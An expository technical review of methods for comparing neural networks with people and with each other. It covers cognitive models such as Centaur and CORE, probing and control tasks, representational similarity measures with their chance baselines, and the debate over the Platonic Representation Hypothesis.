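A model can predict each choice well and still behave nothing like a person when it runs on its own. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines picks the first 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the second 47 times. A rule that predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule generates its own choices, it repeats its first choice forever.

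In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur a game like this, in which the better machine became the worse one after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model better than Llama did. But when it played the game itself, it switched machines less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although the experiment was in its training data. It also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

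Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reported that in the exploration game it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The two research groups measured different things. Many patterns of choice can produce similar earnings, so the missing effect is the more informative result.

Some of Centaur's results also do not require its special training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of a two-stage decision task, without training them on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training could also match brain scans from the task as closely as Centaur did. This is only one task, but Binz and colleagues had used it for both behavioural and neural comparisons.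 LAPITHS, a framework for judging such claims, scores a system on its performance, how general it is, and how closely its structure is modelled on human cognition.

### A smaller model

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. Two of them, Binz and Schulz (2026), have since called Centaur a black box and proposed CORE, a model built from established psychological principles, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur.

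CORE is a stack of six memory layers. Each layer stores associations in a matrix H, which it updates as it reads the transcript:

new H = old H · diag(α) + diag(β) · v · kᵀ

The vector k is a key computed from the current input, and v is the difference between that input and what the memory predicts for the key. If the prediction is perfect, v is zero and the layer stores nothing new. The numbers in α set how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and those in β set how strongly it stores the new association. CORE computes both from the input, so they change with the context.

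Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, but this comparison may favour CORE, because CORE was trained on other sessions of the same experiments and Centaur on the smaller Psych-101 dataset. A fairer comparison is with a transformer, the usual kind of network behind language models, that had the same number of layers and the same training data as CORE. CORE predicted better than this transformer in all 62 studies.

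They also ran CORE on its own, which is the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement. With one memory layer instead of six, it reproduced 22.

CORE is a compact alternative to Centaur and explains more about how choices might arise. However, Binz and Schulz acknowledge that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not, because training determines how it calculates the keys and the learning and forgetting rates. If removing a component makes CORE's predictions worse, CORE needs that component, but this doesn't show that people have it.

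### Looking for disagreement

Two systems can have the same overall accuracy and make completely different mistakes. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed comparing systems image by image with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of images. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, κ is 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks made errors similar to one another's, but that the consistency between networks and people was little above chance. κ does not take into account which wrong answer each system gave. It also cannot be used to compare two systems that are always right, because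 there are no errors to compare.

Controlled experiments can reveal differences between systems that respond alike to ordinary images. Photographs of elephants contain both the animal's outline and its wrinkled grey skin, so a network could recognise elephants by either. Putting elephant skin on the outline of a cat separates the two. Bowers and colleagues call for more experiments like this, which test specific psychological findings. They argue that vision research puts too much weight on how well networks predict large sets of brain and behavioural data, and too little on where the networks fail.

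Defenders of public benchmarks replied that this would split the field into separate models of separate phenomena, and that the critics had no better model. They proposed adding more comparisons with people to the benchmarks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that networks let researchers study human cognition as a whole without neglecting individual phenomena. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would be important in modelling vision, but disagreed about what models are for and how to compare them with people.

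A benchmark can include controlled experiments, so the two proposals are partly compatible. But if researchers average the results, a network could pass many tests that almost any rival would pass, fail one that distinguishes between mechanisms, and still have the best overall score.

Researchers can also use a network to create the test images. Two inputs are metamers for a system if it responds to them identically. For example, certain mixtures of red and green light look the same to people as pure yellow. To make a metamer for a network, researchers choose a photograph and a layer, start from random noise, and adjust the pixels until the activity at that layer matches the activity for the photograph. If the network keeps the same information as people do, people who are shown the result should recognise the object in it. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported that people often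 could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of networks. Those layers responded in the same way to images that look entirely different to people, which a test using ordinary photographs would not have revealed.

Muzellec and Kar (2026) look for disagreement in internal activity instead of behaviour. Researchers usually test whether a network's units can predict the responses of neurons. Muzellec and Kar also predicted the units from the neurons, which worked less well.

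The adding networks show why the direction of prediction matters. The original has hidden units x1 and x2, while both hidden units in the third network are 0.59(x1 + x2). If the third network were a brain, the original would predict its activity perfectly. The brain's activity would give only the sum, which explains half the variance of each of the original's units when x1 and x2 are independent and equally variable. Metamers also distinguish these networks, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical hidden patterns in the third network but different ones in the original. Neither method distinguishes the original from the stretched network, because their hidden layers have the same metamers and each predicts the other perfectly.

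## Reading structure from the hidden activity of one network

Researchers can also record a network's hidden activity and look for structure in it. Bullinaria tried the standard tools of the 1990s on the reading network, which is a good test case because part of the structure is known in advance. The network pronounces "pint" with the long "i" of "gibe", and "give" with the short "i" of "tint". Its hidden activity must therefore separate "give" from "gibe" in a way the output units can use, and a tool that doesn't show this separation has missed part of the structure.

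The simplest approach is to look at one hidden unit at a time. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a network with ten hidden units that learned to judge 576 simple logical arguments. One unit's activity fell into three bands, averaging 0.03 when the main connective was "or", 0.11 for "if... then" and 0.82 for "not both... and". But the method relies on a special kind of unit whose activity tends to form bands. In NETtalk, which used ordinary units, Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one unit that responded only to vowels, but most units were involved in several regularities.

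### Clustering

Hierarchical clustering compares whole patterns of activity. It measures the distance between every pair of patterns, merges the closest two into a cluster, and keeps merging the closest patterns or clusters until they form a single tree.

In *Parallel networks that learn to pronounce English text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activity of NETtalk's 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, then clustered the averages into a tree. Vowels separated completely from consonants. This was an early example of a result that did not depend on the particular network. Three networks with different random starting weights ended with completely different weights, and no unit in one could be matched with a unit in another, yet their trees differed only in the details.

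In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) found that a version of the network also arranged vowels by the position of the tongue, although nothing in its output code described the tongue's position. Rosenberg then found that much of this arrangement, which looked like a discovery about phonetics, was already present in the statistics of which letters spell which vowels. A structure may recur across networks simply because it is in their training data.

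Bullinaria's network produced a similarly sensible tree for 65 average patterns, but the tree for individual words was less accurate. Among 72 examples of the letter "i", one branch held mostly long sounds and the other mostly short ones. "Give" was on the branch with "gibe", and "pint" was with "tint". The tree showed that the network had learned the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel, but it did not show whether the network had learned the exceptions.

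Words with similar spellings produce similar hidden activity. Ordinary distance counts a difference in any hidden unit equally, but the output units are more sensitive to some differences than others. A small difference in hidden activity between "give" and "gibe" can change the pronunciation if it lies in a direction that strongly affects the output units. The distances in this example were also nearly equal, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the points hardly formed clusters.

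### Principal components and scaling

To plot the 300-dimensional patterns, researchers look for two or three dimensions that preserve most of the information. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If P_iα is the activity of hidden unit i for input α, and ⟨P_i⟩ is that unit's average, the calculation starts from the covariance matrix:

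S_ij = Σ_α (P_iα − ⟨P_i⟩)(P_jα − ⟨P_j⟩)

The principal components are the eigenvectors of S, the directions v for which Sv = λv. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but again put "give" with the wrong words. The first three together accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance, and only 38 per cent even in a version of the network with 30 hidden units.

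Capturing a higher percentage of the variance would not have guaranteed a better picture. Suppose the two inputs to the stretched adding network, where h1 = 10x1 and h2 = x2, are independent and have equal variance. The first principal component then depends only on x1 and accounts for 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of the variance. A researcher who kept only that component would lose x2, which affects the output just as much as x1.

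Multidimensional scaling produces a flat map by moving points until the rank order of the distances between them matches the original order as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the correlation between the two orders was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. Exception words moved towards the edges of their clusters, but many were still in the wrong cluster, because scaling can only reproduce the original distances, and "give" was already near "gibe".

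### Discriminant analysis

In discriminant analysis, the researcher labels each point with the correct answer, here a long or short "i", and the method finds the direction that best separates the two groups. Its score is B/S, the variance between the groups divided by the total variance along that direction. A score of 1 means that all the points in each group have the same position along that direction.

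With 160 points, Bullinaria obtained a score of 1.0000. Assigning the same points to two groups at random also gave 1.0000.

The direction has 300 adjustable numbers, one for each hidden unit. Placing 160 points at chosen positions along it means solving 160 equations with 300 unknowns, which is generally possible whatever the labels are. The perfect score is therefore not evidence about the network. Using all 511 training examples reduced the score for random groups to 0.61, while the real groups still scored 0.98. But the direction then misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

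Bullinaria next generated 14,766 words and invented words to determine the direction more precisely. The score fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped, with exceptions such as "give" and "pint" among the worst cases. More data could not remove a mismatch between the method and the network. Discriminant analysis favours compact groups, but the network only has to put each word on the right side of a boundary, however spread out the words on that side are.

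### The network's own output weights

The network already contains a direction for each speech sound, namely the weights into that sound's output unit. Projecting a hidden pattern onto them gives

D_jα = Σ_i W_ij P_iα − θ_j

where W_ij is the weight from hidden unit i to output unit j, and θ_j is that output's threshold. D_jα is the total that determines the output, so "give" and "pint" have to fall on the correct sides.

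Each word's distance from the boundary is the useful information. Exceptions such as "pint" were close to it, as were words such as "hive", which follow the rule but have irregular neighbours such as "give". Bullinaria used these distances to predict which words people would be slow to name. When Bullinaria shrank all the weights to imitate brain damage, the network tended to misread the words closest to the boundary first. These were mostly uncommon exceptions, which people with surface dyslexia also tend to misread.

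In a network with 300 hidden units, the best direction found by discriminant analysis was at an angle of 113 degrees to the direction the network used, where 0 would be a perfect match. With 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees. The extra units gave the method more ways to separate the labels without finding the direction the network used.

Output projections are also the same in the original and stretched adding networks, whose distances and principal components differ.

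However, they apply directly only to the last hidden layer. Large language models have dozens of layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a technique called the logit lens, which applies the final output weights to earlier layers anyway. This can mislead if those layers use a different format. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tried it about halfway through Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks of layers. The lens's next-word guess matched the full model's only 5.5 per cent of the time. Output weights trained specifically for that point raised the figure to 30.2 per cent.

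### Linear probes and control labels

Such specially trained weights are an example of a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from hidden activity while the network itself stays fixed. For hidden activity h, it calculates

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers test probes on examples left out of their training, which would have exposed the perfect score on 160 points. High accuracy shows that the property is linearly decodable. It may still reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has worked out.

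*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels to measure how well probes can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

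| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was almost no better at the real task but much better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The higher accuracy on the first layer may therefore have come from that layer making individual words easier to recognise.

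Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. It gives "love" the same label in every sentence, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorises words, not how well it can learn a task that resembles language. They also favoured using the best-performing probe, however complex. Researchers still disagree about this, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

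Control labels work best when they preserve the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes trained on the real labels outperformed their counterparts trained on shuffled labels.

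### Untrained networks as a baseline

Even a selective probe may be decoding something that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to their emotions because of a statistical error. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many copies of a network with random weights and calculating

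p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing did. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks, though the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. A random network still carries a good deal of information about which words are in its input, and those words often reveal the answer. A layer that fails the test may therefore still contain the information, but there is no clear evidence that training added to it. Rosenberg's discovery about vowels and spelling was a similar correction, made without random networks.

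Another trained model can also serve as a baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, which kind of response the model would give. The same sort of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses, so much of the success evidently came from differences between the prompts.

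### Information that a network does not use

A probe can pass all these checks and still recover a quantity that does not affect the network's output. In the original adding network, a probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers x1 − x2 perfectly from the hidden units. But the network outputs x1 + x2, so raising h1 and lowering h2 by the same amount changes the probe's output but not the network's.

Language models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that, in one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74 per cent of the trials a model had got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

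Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activity into features, then listed those most closely aligned with the probe and those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only about 12 per cent of the leading features were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features found only on the probe list and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. On held-out statements, with slightly larger sets, removing shared features changed 12 per cent of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 9 per cent. The study covers one probe in one model, but it shows that even a useful probe's weights can be a poor guide to which features the model uses.

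### Important features with little variance

Researchers can also overlook features that a network does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32 binary inputs to report two things. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, and each determined one output. To measure a feature's strength, they predicted the hidden activity from the feature's value:

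R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activity)

In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its output for the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. They confirmed that both features mattered by pushing the activity along each feature's direction. This reversed the output for that feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

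The imbalance had two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to occupy more of the variance. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can combine "at least one" with "not both", or combine "the first without the second" with "the second without the first". These methods produce different hidden patterns, so the variance spreads over more directions. When the network learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. However, some image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

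In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained recurrent networks to stop at a reward on a virtual track, using their speed to keep track of their location. In a representative network, the first two principal components of its hidden activity traced the location clearly. The sixth explained only 4.1 per cent of the variance, yet holding it fixed cut performance by 93 per cent on trials where no cue marked the reward. The network needed the first 15 components to perform nearly perfectly, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds.

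Salfati found the same problem in GPT-2. Eight of its 768 directions accounted for about 95 per cent of the variance in its middle layers, but keeping only those eight raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Salfati suggests multiplying a direction's variance by the output's sensitivity to it. If sensitivity means the squared output weight, this works for the stretched adding network. The first hidden unit has 100 times the variance of the second and a hundredth of the sensitivity, so their products are equal.

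Measuring sensitivity is harder when nobody knows which outputs to examine. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues warn that researchers usually intervene on features that variance-based tools have already found, so they may confirm those features and miss others. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Every step of the calculation has an exact meaning, but the intermediate values are designed to be unreadable without the key.

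## Measuring how similar two networks' representations are

Clustering, probes and output projections describe one network at a time. To learn whether a second network, or a brain, has the same structure, researchers have to compare two sets of hidden activity. They can't pair units by their order, because that order is arbitrary. Trying other pairings may not help, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg found with NETtalk, and if the networks have different widths, some units will always be left without a partner. Brains have the same problem, since the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ between people by a factor of two (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*).

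Most measures compare whole patterns of activity. Researchers give both networks the same n inputs and record the hidden units' activity in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. They usually subtract each unit's average from its column before comparing the tables. Each row of X corresponds to the same row of Y because both come from the same input, but the columns need not correspond. Any measure has to ignore some differences between the tables, such as the order of the columns, and researchers mainly disagree about what else it should ignore.

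### Five measures

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define all the measures below.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It lists the distances between all pairs of rows in X, does the same for Y, and correlates the ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y))

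D_X and D_Y are the two lists of distances. The score is 1 if the pairs of inputs are in the same order, from most to least alike, in both networks. Rotating all the patterns, multiplying them all by the same number, or distorting them in any way that keeps the distances in order doesn't change the score. Stretching a single unit usually changes it, so anyone who uses RSA assumes that the relative scales of the units mean something.

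Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares inner products. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA also ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. But it uses the actual sizes of the inner products, so directions with high variance dominate the score. Other versions replace the inner product with a function, called a kernel, that can give more weight to inputs that are close together.

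Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores much more. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of the r correlations it finds:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ... + ρᵣ) / r

Applying an invertible linear transformation to either network's representation doesn't change this score. As a result, a direction with almost no variance, which may be noise, counts as much as the direction with the most variance. A variant called SVCCA reduces the noise by keeping only the leading principal components before running CCA, but this again assumes that important directions have high variance.

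The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. This form of the measure requires the two representations to have the same number of units. It also counts a difference in overall scale as dissimilarity, though some versions allow rescaling.

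Mutual nearest neighbours uses the least information about distance. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k other inputs whose patterns are closest to it in X, and N_Y(i) the k closest in Y. The score is the average proportion of neighbours in common:

mNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A nearest-neighbour measure of similarity ignores any change that leaves each input's k nearest neighbours the same, even if the change greatly distorts the overall arrangement. The researcher has to choose k, which sets the scale at which agreement counts.

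The adding networks show how much depends on the choice of measure. The stretched network is the original with one hidden unit rescaled, while the third network does the addition in its hidden layer. These are the scores for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Measure | Original and stretched | Original and third |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, with straight-line distances | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
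| Average canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance, with both scaled to unit size | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

CKA gives the same score to the stretched network, which is a harmless rescaling of the original, and to the third network, which adds in a different way. CCA gives both a perfect score. The third network's hidden layer holds only the sum x1 + x2, which the original's activity also contains, so the only canonical correlation is 1 and the score doesn't reflect the loss of everything else. RSA separates the two cases because the third network puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the same point, while no two points in the original are further apart. But RSA also gives the stretched network a lower score, and Braun and colleagues' elephants show how far such changes can go without affecting the output. The choice between these measures depends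 on whether the stretch counts as a real difference.

### Scores when nothing is shared

The 0.75 in the last row is only slightly above the two-thirds expected by chance. With four inputs, each has only three possible neighbours, and two random choices of two from three overlap by two-thirds on average. In general, if two networks are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in one network match its k neighbours in the other only by chance. With n inputs, the expected number in common is k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives an expected score of k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

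The null baseline of a measure is the score it gives when there is no real relation to find. For CKA it can be very high. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of pairing the rows of X with the rows of Y at random:

average CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the activity effectively uses. If K = XXᵀ is the table of inner products between inputs, then

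P_X = (sum of K's diagonal entries)² / ‖K‖²

Activity that varies equally along five directions and no others has a participation ratio of 5.

Now suppose that both networks produce nothing but independent Gaussian noise, with d units each. The n diagonal entries of K are each about d, so their sum is about nd. The other entries, of which there are nearly n², average zero, but their squares average d. This makes ‖K‖² about nd² + n²d, and therefore

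P ≈ (nd)² / (nd² + n²d) = nd / (n + d)

average CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

CKA can be high even when two networks share nothing. With 1,000 inputs, CKA between two such networks is about 0.09 if each has 100 units, 0.5 if each has 1,000, and 0.89 if each has 8,000. This happens because random patterns in a space with many dimensions are all about the same length and nearly at right angles to one another. Both networks have this arrangement, which raises their CKA.

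Activity in trained networks is less evenly spread than noise, so its participation ratio and baseline are usually lower than expected from the width alone. The inflation also affects networks that are related. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of representations whose true CKA (the value with unlimited inputs) was fixed below 1. They proved that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows.

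Other measures have their own baselines. CCA can find matching weighted sums of units in almost any data once there are about as many units as inputs, for much the same reason that Bullinaria's discriminant analysis separated randomly labelled points perfectly. RSA stayed near zero for unrelated noise in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. A debiased form of CKA leaves out each input's inner product with itself and averages zero when the pairing is random.

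### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would typically be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 more than three. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers with noise, the best CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

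Large networks tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones. A score that rises with network size may therefore reflect the baseline, the search across layers, or a real increase in similarity. Gröger and colleagues correct for the first two by shuffling the inputs, which breaks the link between the networks but leaves each network's own activity intact:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
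2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's activity, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that the activity for one input now sits opposite the activity for another.
3. Calculate all the similarities again and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and T from lowest to highest. For a 5 per cent significance level, the 191st of these 201 values is the threshold, c.
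6. Calculate the calibrated score:

calibrated score = max((T − c) / (1 − c), 0)

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Step 3 has to repeat the whole search, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest result still inflates the score.

Calibration can reverse a comparison. Suppose a small network scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.66 against a threshold of 0.60. The large network has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the small one.

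A permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the inputs are interchangeable. This assumption fails when the inputs include groups of similar items, such as frames from the same film, so a researcher would have to shuffle in a way that preserves those groups.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections became important in a dispute about whether neural networks are all coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from images, text or something else. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

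Their main evidence came from giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then comparing the two sets of activity. The better a language model was at its own task, the more nearest neighbours it shared with the vision networks. The overlap was small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement for one typical pair of networks and got 0.135 for k = 10. On average, an image and its caption therefore shared 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

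Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kind of data. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision networks:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity, for one family of vision networks | 0.89 | 0.39 |
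| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, but the tendency for CKA and the other global measures to rise with capability largely disappeared. A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between close neighbours showed no clear similarity. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike in which inputs are near which others, but not in how near they are or in the overall arrangement.

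### How local the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 items, ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent. A picture of a car may have another vehicle as its nearest neighbour in both networks simply because such a small collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but very low. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision network and the same model of car for a language model.

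The overlap did not fall when k was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size. It also fell much less between networks trained on the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues enlarged a different collection from 256 to 16,384 images and found that the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed. Vision and language networks evidently represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently.

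One possible explanation is that captions leave out details. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. More detailed captions increased the similarity, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. CKA between vision and language networks then reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value between two vision networks. RSA, which takes account of the order of all the distances, reached only 51 to 58 per cent.

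They also checked whether newer language models continued the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the newer models' average did. It partly continued on two older tests that are closer to the task of predicting text.

### Whether the divide is about scale or distance

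In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that the Aristotelian argument compares measures that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If only mutual nearest neighbours rises with capability, either difference could be the reason.

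They constructed the missing combinations. For a global measure without distances, they used minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links and makes the total length of the links as small as possible. If T_X and T_Y are the sets of links in the two networks' trees, then

tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

To bring distances in at either scale, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight:

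w = exp(−|ln d_X − ln d_Y| / t)

Here d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two networks, after scaling, and t sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and practically zero when t is 0.01.

After calibration, tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did. With t at 0.1, the neighbour measure kept 39 per cent of its original value and the tree measure 35 per cent. With t at 0.01, each kept about 6 per cent. A stricter weight lowers any score, but the rise with capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on relational structure (which inputs are linked to which), both locally and globally, and much less on exact distances.

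The tree is less global than it sounds, however, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, as Shi and colleagues point out. In their comparisons of vision and language networks, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. This largely explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the tree and neighbour measures. There were usually more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number increased with model size.

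They also question the result that started this part of the dispute. When calibration is applied to the best score among many layer pairs, the threshold depends mostly on the pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the most real similarity. A large network can therefore get a high threshold and lose its calibrated score because of one layer with very high effective dimension, even if that layer has nothing to do with the match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

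When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either the middle ones or the last ones, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. But these trends are fragile. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activity values before comparing networks. Without the clipping, the correlation for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours also reversed. Two of the families had only three model sizes. Calibration hardly changed the trend for debiased CKA in Shi and colleagues' results but removed it in Gröger and colleagues' table. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across families.

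The papers all report that, at a coarse level, vision and language networks place the same items close together much more often than chance would predict. None of the papers establishes whether the overall arrangement of items becomes more similar across the two kinds of network as the networks get larger.

### When two training runs agree

Agreement between two runs of the same small network is easier to study. Shi and colleagues used linear autoencoders, two-layer linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. Like the adding networks, an autoencoder has many equivalent solutions, and Braun and colleagues' proofs had not shown which ones training reaches.

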